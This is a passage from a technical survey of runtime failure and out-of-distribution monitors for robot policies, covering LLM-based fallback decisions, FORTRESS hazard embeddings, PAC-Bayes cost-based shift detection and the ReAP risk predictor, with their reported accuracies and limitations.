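Describing the scene in text removes some harmless novelty before scoring. A list of objects still contains "cup" and "plate" when the lighting changes, as long as the detector recognises them. But the list also omits a two-centimetre shift in the cup's position that could make the gripper miss.

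If the score exceeds the threshold, a larger language model decides whether the robot should continue or use one of several prepared fallbacks, such as landing elsewhere. The researchers tested this decision on written scenarios for an air taxi. A positive is an anomaly that endangers the aircraft, and the rates are calculated per anomalous scenario.

| Model | TPR | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
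| GPT-3.5 Turbo, immediate answer | 97% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step-by-step reasoning | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 89% | 10% |

Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4 much better at recognising danger but took 18.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.028 seconds for the small embedding model. Both models date from 2023, so newer ones may be faster or more accurate. The scenarios also give the model a correct written description, which a camera and object detector may fail to provide.

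While the language model runs, the planner chooses movements that keep the fallbacks within reach. It plans one path to the original goal and one to each recovery region, and makes the recovery paths share their first K steps, where K is the longest expected wait. If the model answers within that time and selects a fallback, the robot is guaranteed to reach the chosen region by a fixed deadline. In 500 simulated drone scenarios, the robot always reached the chosen region, compared with 23% of the time for a planner that ignored the delay.

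This result tests the planner but not whether the model chose correctly. The simulation allowed only 1.5 seconds for the model's answer. The drone averages about 2.5 metres a second, so it would fly less than four metres in that time, but 47 metres during GPT-4's measured reasoning time. A robot that has to wait that long needs to slow down or hover, and its recovery regions need to stay reachable.

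False alarms from the fast check can therefore delay the robot even when the language model dismisses them. If the monitor examined 20 frames a second with a threshold at the 95th percentile, it would flag one normal frame a second on average, and the robot could spend much of its time waiting. Unlike a plain novelty score, this system needs scene descriptions, prepared fallbacks, a model of the robot's movement and a known limit on the language model's delay.

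#### Reasoning about hazards in advance

In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) moved the slow reasoning to before the alarm. Their system, FORTRESS, has a large model list possible dangers for the robot's surroundings, such as "near human" or "high temperature". It embeds each phrase and measures its cosine distance to a new scene description. If this distance falls below a threshold set from safe descriptions, the system treats the scene as unsafe. Unlike a novelty score, which rises as a scene moves away from normal data, this alarm depends on how close the scene comes to a named danger. An unusual but harmless vase could be far from the safe descriptions but also far from every danger, so it would not count as unsafe.

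On scene descriptions from a real ANYmal robot in a room under construction, FORTRESS reached a TPR of 82% and a TNR of 98% per description, using ten danger phrases and Qwen2 embeddings. With two other embedding models, the TPR fell to 59% and 51%, and the TNR to 87% and 82%. Asking the reasoning model o3-mini about each scene gave a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 80%. The balanced accuracy of FORTRESS was slightly higher than o3-mini's with its best embedding model (90% against 87%), but lower with either of the other two.

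FORTRESS uses these distances to plan a safe route after a separate monitor raises an alarm. If the danger list has no phrase close to "a slippery glass", the system may classify the glass as safe.

### Detecting a drop in performance

A monitor can ignore appearance and measure how well the robot is doing. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) counts a new set of environments as OOD only if the policy's expected cost there is higher than in training. For grasping, the cost of an episode is 0 if the robot lifts the object properly and 1 if it doesn't, so the expected cost is the failure rate.

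The method first needs an upper bound B on the training cost that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The researchers obtain it with PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a learned policy's average cost in new environments drawn from the training distribution. After n new episodes with average cost C_new, the monitor raises an alarm if

C_new − √( ln(1/δ′) / (2n) ) > B.

The square root allows for chance variation in a small sample. The probability of a false alarm per batch is at most δ + δ′. In the grasping experiment, B was 0.1 with δ = 0.01. With δ′ = 0.04, that limit is 5%, and the monitor needs the following number of failures.

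| New episodes | Failures needed for an alarm |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 100 | 23 |

The method can quickly detect a collapse in performance, but not a modest decline. If the failure rate rises from 10% to 20%, even 100 episodes will usually not be enough to detect the change.

Farid and colleagues trained a simulated arm to grasp mugs and then gave it bowls. Their cost-based monitor detected the change after four attempts in simulation and after three on a real arm. In a simulated drone task, they rearranged the obstacles in a way that barely changed the policy's cost. Two scores based on the policy's output probabilities flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test batches, while the cost-based monitor flagged 0.1%.

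The method can also detect failures when the policy's inputs look familiar. When a fan blew a real drone off course, the wind did not appear in the depth images the policy received. The monitor still raised an alarm at the highest wind speed, about 5 metres a second, because the drone flew closer to the obstacles. It was less sensitive to narrower gaps between obstacles, and after ten real flights the evidence of worse performance was still too weak for an alarm.

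Unlike a pure novelty score, this method needs a measured cost for each completed episode and a proven bound on normal performance. It also requires training the policy in a particular way, with 500 mugs for the arm and 20,000 simulated environments for the drone. For an existing policy, a developer could instead calculate a bound from independent test runs in the original scene.

The monitor's main drawback is that it detects failures only after they happen. It can show an operator that the arm performs worse under the new lamp, but it cannot stop the gripper from knocking over the first glass. Farid and colleagues suggest future work on predicting task performance in advance.

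### Learning from failed rollouts

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the risk of failure during the episode. Its monitor trains on both successful and failed rollouts, like the learned detector in *SAFE: Multitask Failure Detection*. A frozen DINOv2 encoder extracts features from the camera images, and a small network learns to turn them into a risk between 0 and 1.

The training labels require only the outcome of each rollout. Every frame of a successful rollout has a target of 0. In a failed rollout with T frames numbered from 0, frame t has a target of t/(T − 1), which rises steadily from 0 to 1. These gradual targets avoid labelling early, normal-looking frames as complete failures, but they are only a rough guide to risk. If the arm drops a cup in the last second, the frame halfway through still has a target of 0.5.

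A second network estimates how the policy's planned actions will change the visual features, and the monitor calculates the risk of both the current and predicted states. It raises an alarm if either risk is too high, so it can warn that the gripper is about to close in the wrong place while the current image still looks normal.

The table compares balanced accuracy per episode, in per cent, on three real two-armed tasks with 40 test rollouts each. The novelty scores use the policy's internal features.

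| Monitor | Fold cloth | Stack plates | Pick cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 66.4 | 72.1 | 69.5 |
| logpZO | 65.0 | 89.3 | 63.2 |
| Random network distillation and action uncertainty | 51.3 | 75.9 | 80.0 |
| SAFE-MLP, trained on failures | 68.8 | 89.2 | 68.1 |
| ReAP | 71.3 | 90.0 | 80.0 |

ReAP was best or tied for best on every task, but its lead was sometimes very small. Plate stacking had only 30 successful rollouts, so one more false alarm would lower balanced accuracy by 1.7 points, more than twice ReAP's lead over logpZO.

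In simulation, monitors that used novelty had higher balanced accuracy than ReAP in three of four settings, but ReAP raised alarms earlier. With the OpenVLA policy, the monitor that combined novelty with action uncertainty reached 80.8%, compared with 77.0% for ReAP, but its alarms came about half an episode after the failure began. ReAP's alarms came slightly before the failure on average. A vision-language model estimated when each failure began, so these times are approximate.

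False alarms remained common in some settings. In one run with OpenVLA, ReAP caught 62 of 75 failures but stopped 21 of 75 successful episodes, or 28%. With the policy π0, it caught 51 of 60 failures and stopped only 3 of 90 successful episodes.

When Liu and colleagues plotted DINOv2 features in two dimensions, frames grouped mainly by task, and failures lay close to successes from the same task. A distance score would therefore respond more to a change of task than to a failure. But a network trained with failure labels on the averaged features could still predict risk fairly well, so the features contain evidence of failure that the labels help the network find.

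The drawback is having to collect failed rollouts. ReAP used 200 training rollouts for folding cloth and about 40 for each of the other two real tasks, plus separate data for validation and calibration. Collecting failures from the table-clearing arm would mean letting it drop cups and knock over glasses, or staging those failures safely.

Failure labels helped much less when the task was new. Liu and colleagues trained the monitors on seven simulated household tasks, set the thresholds with data from three new tasks, and tested the monitors on those three. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 67.7% (standard deviation 7.0 points), compared with 66.1% for random network distillation, which trained only on successes.
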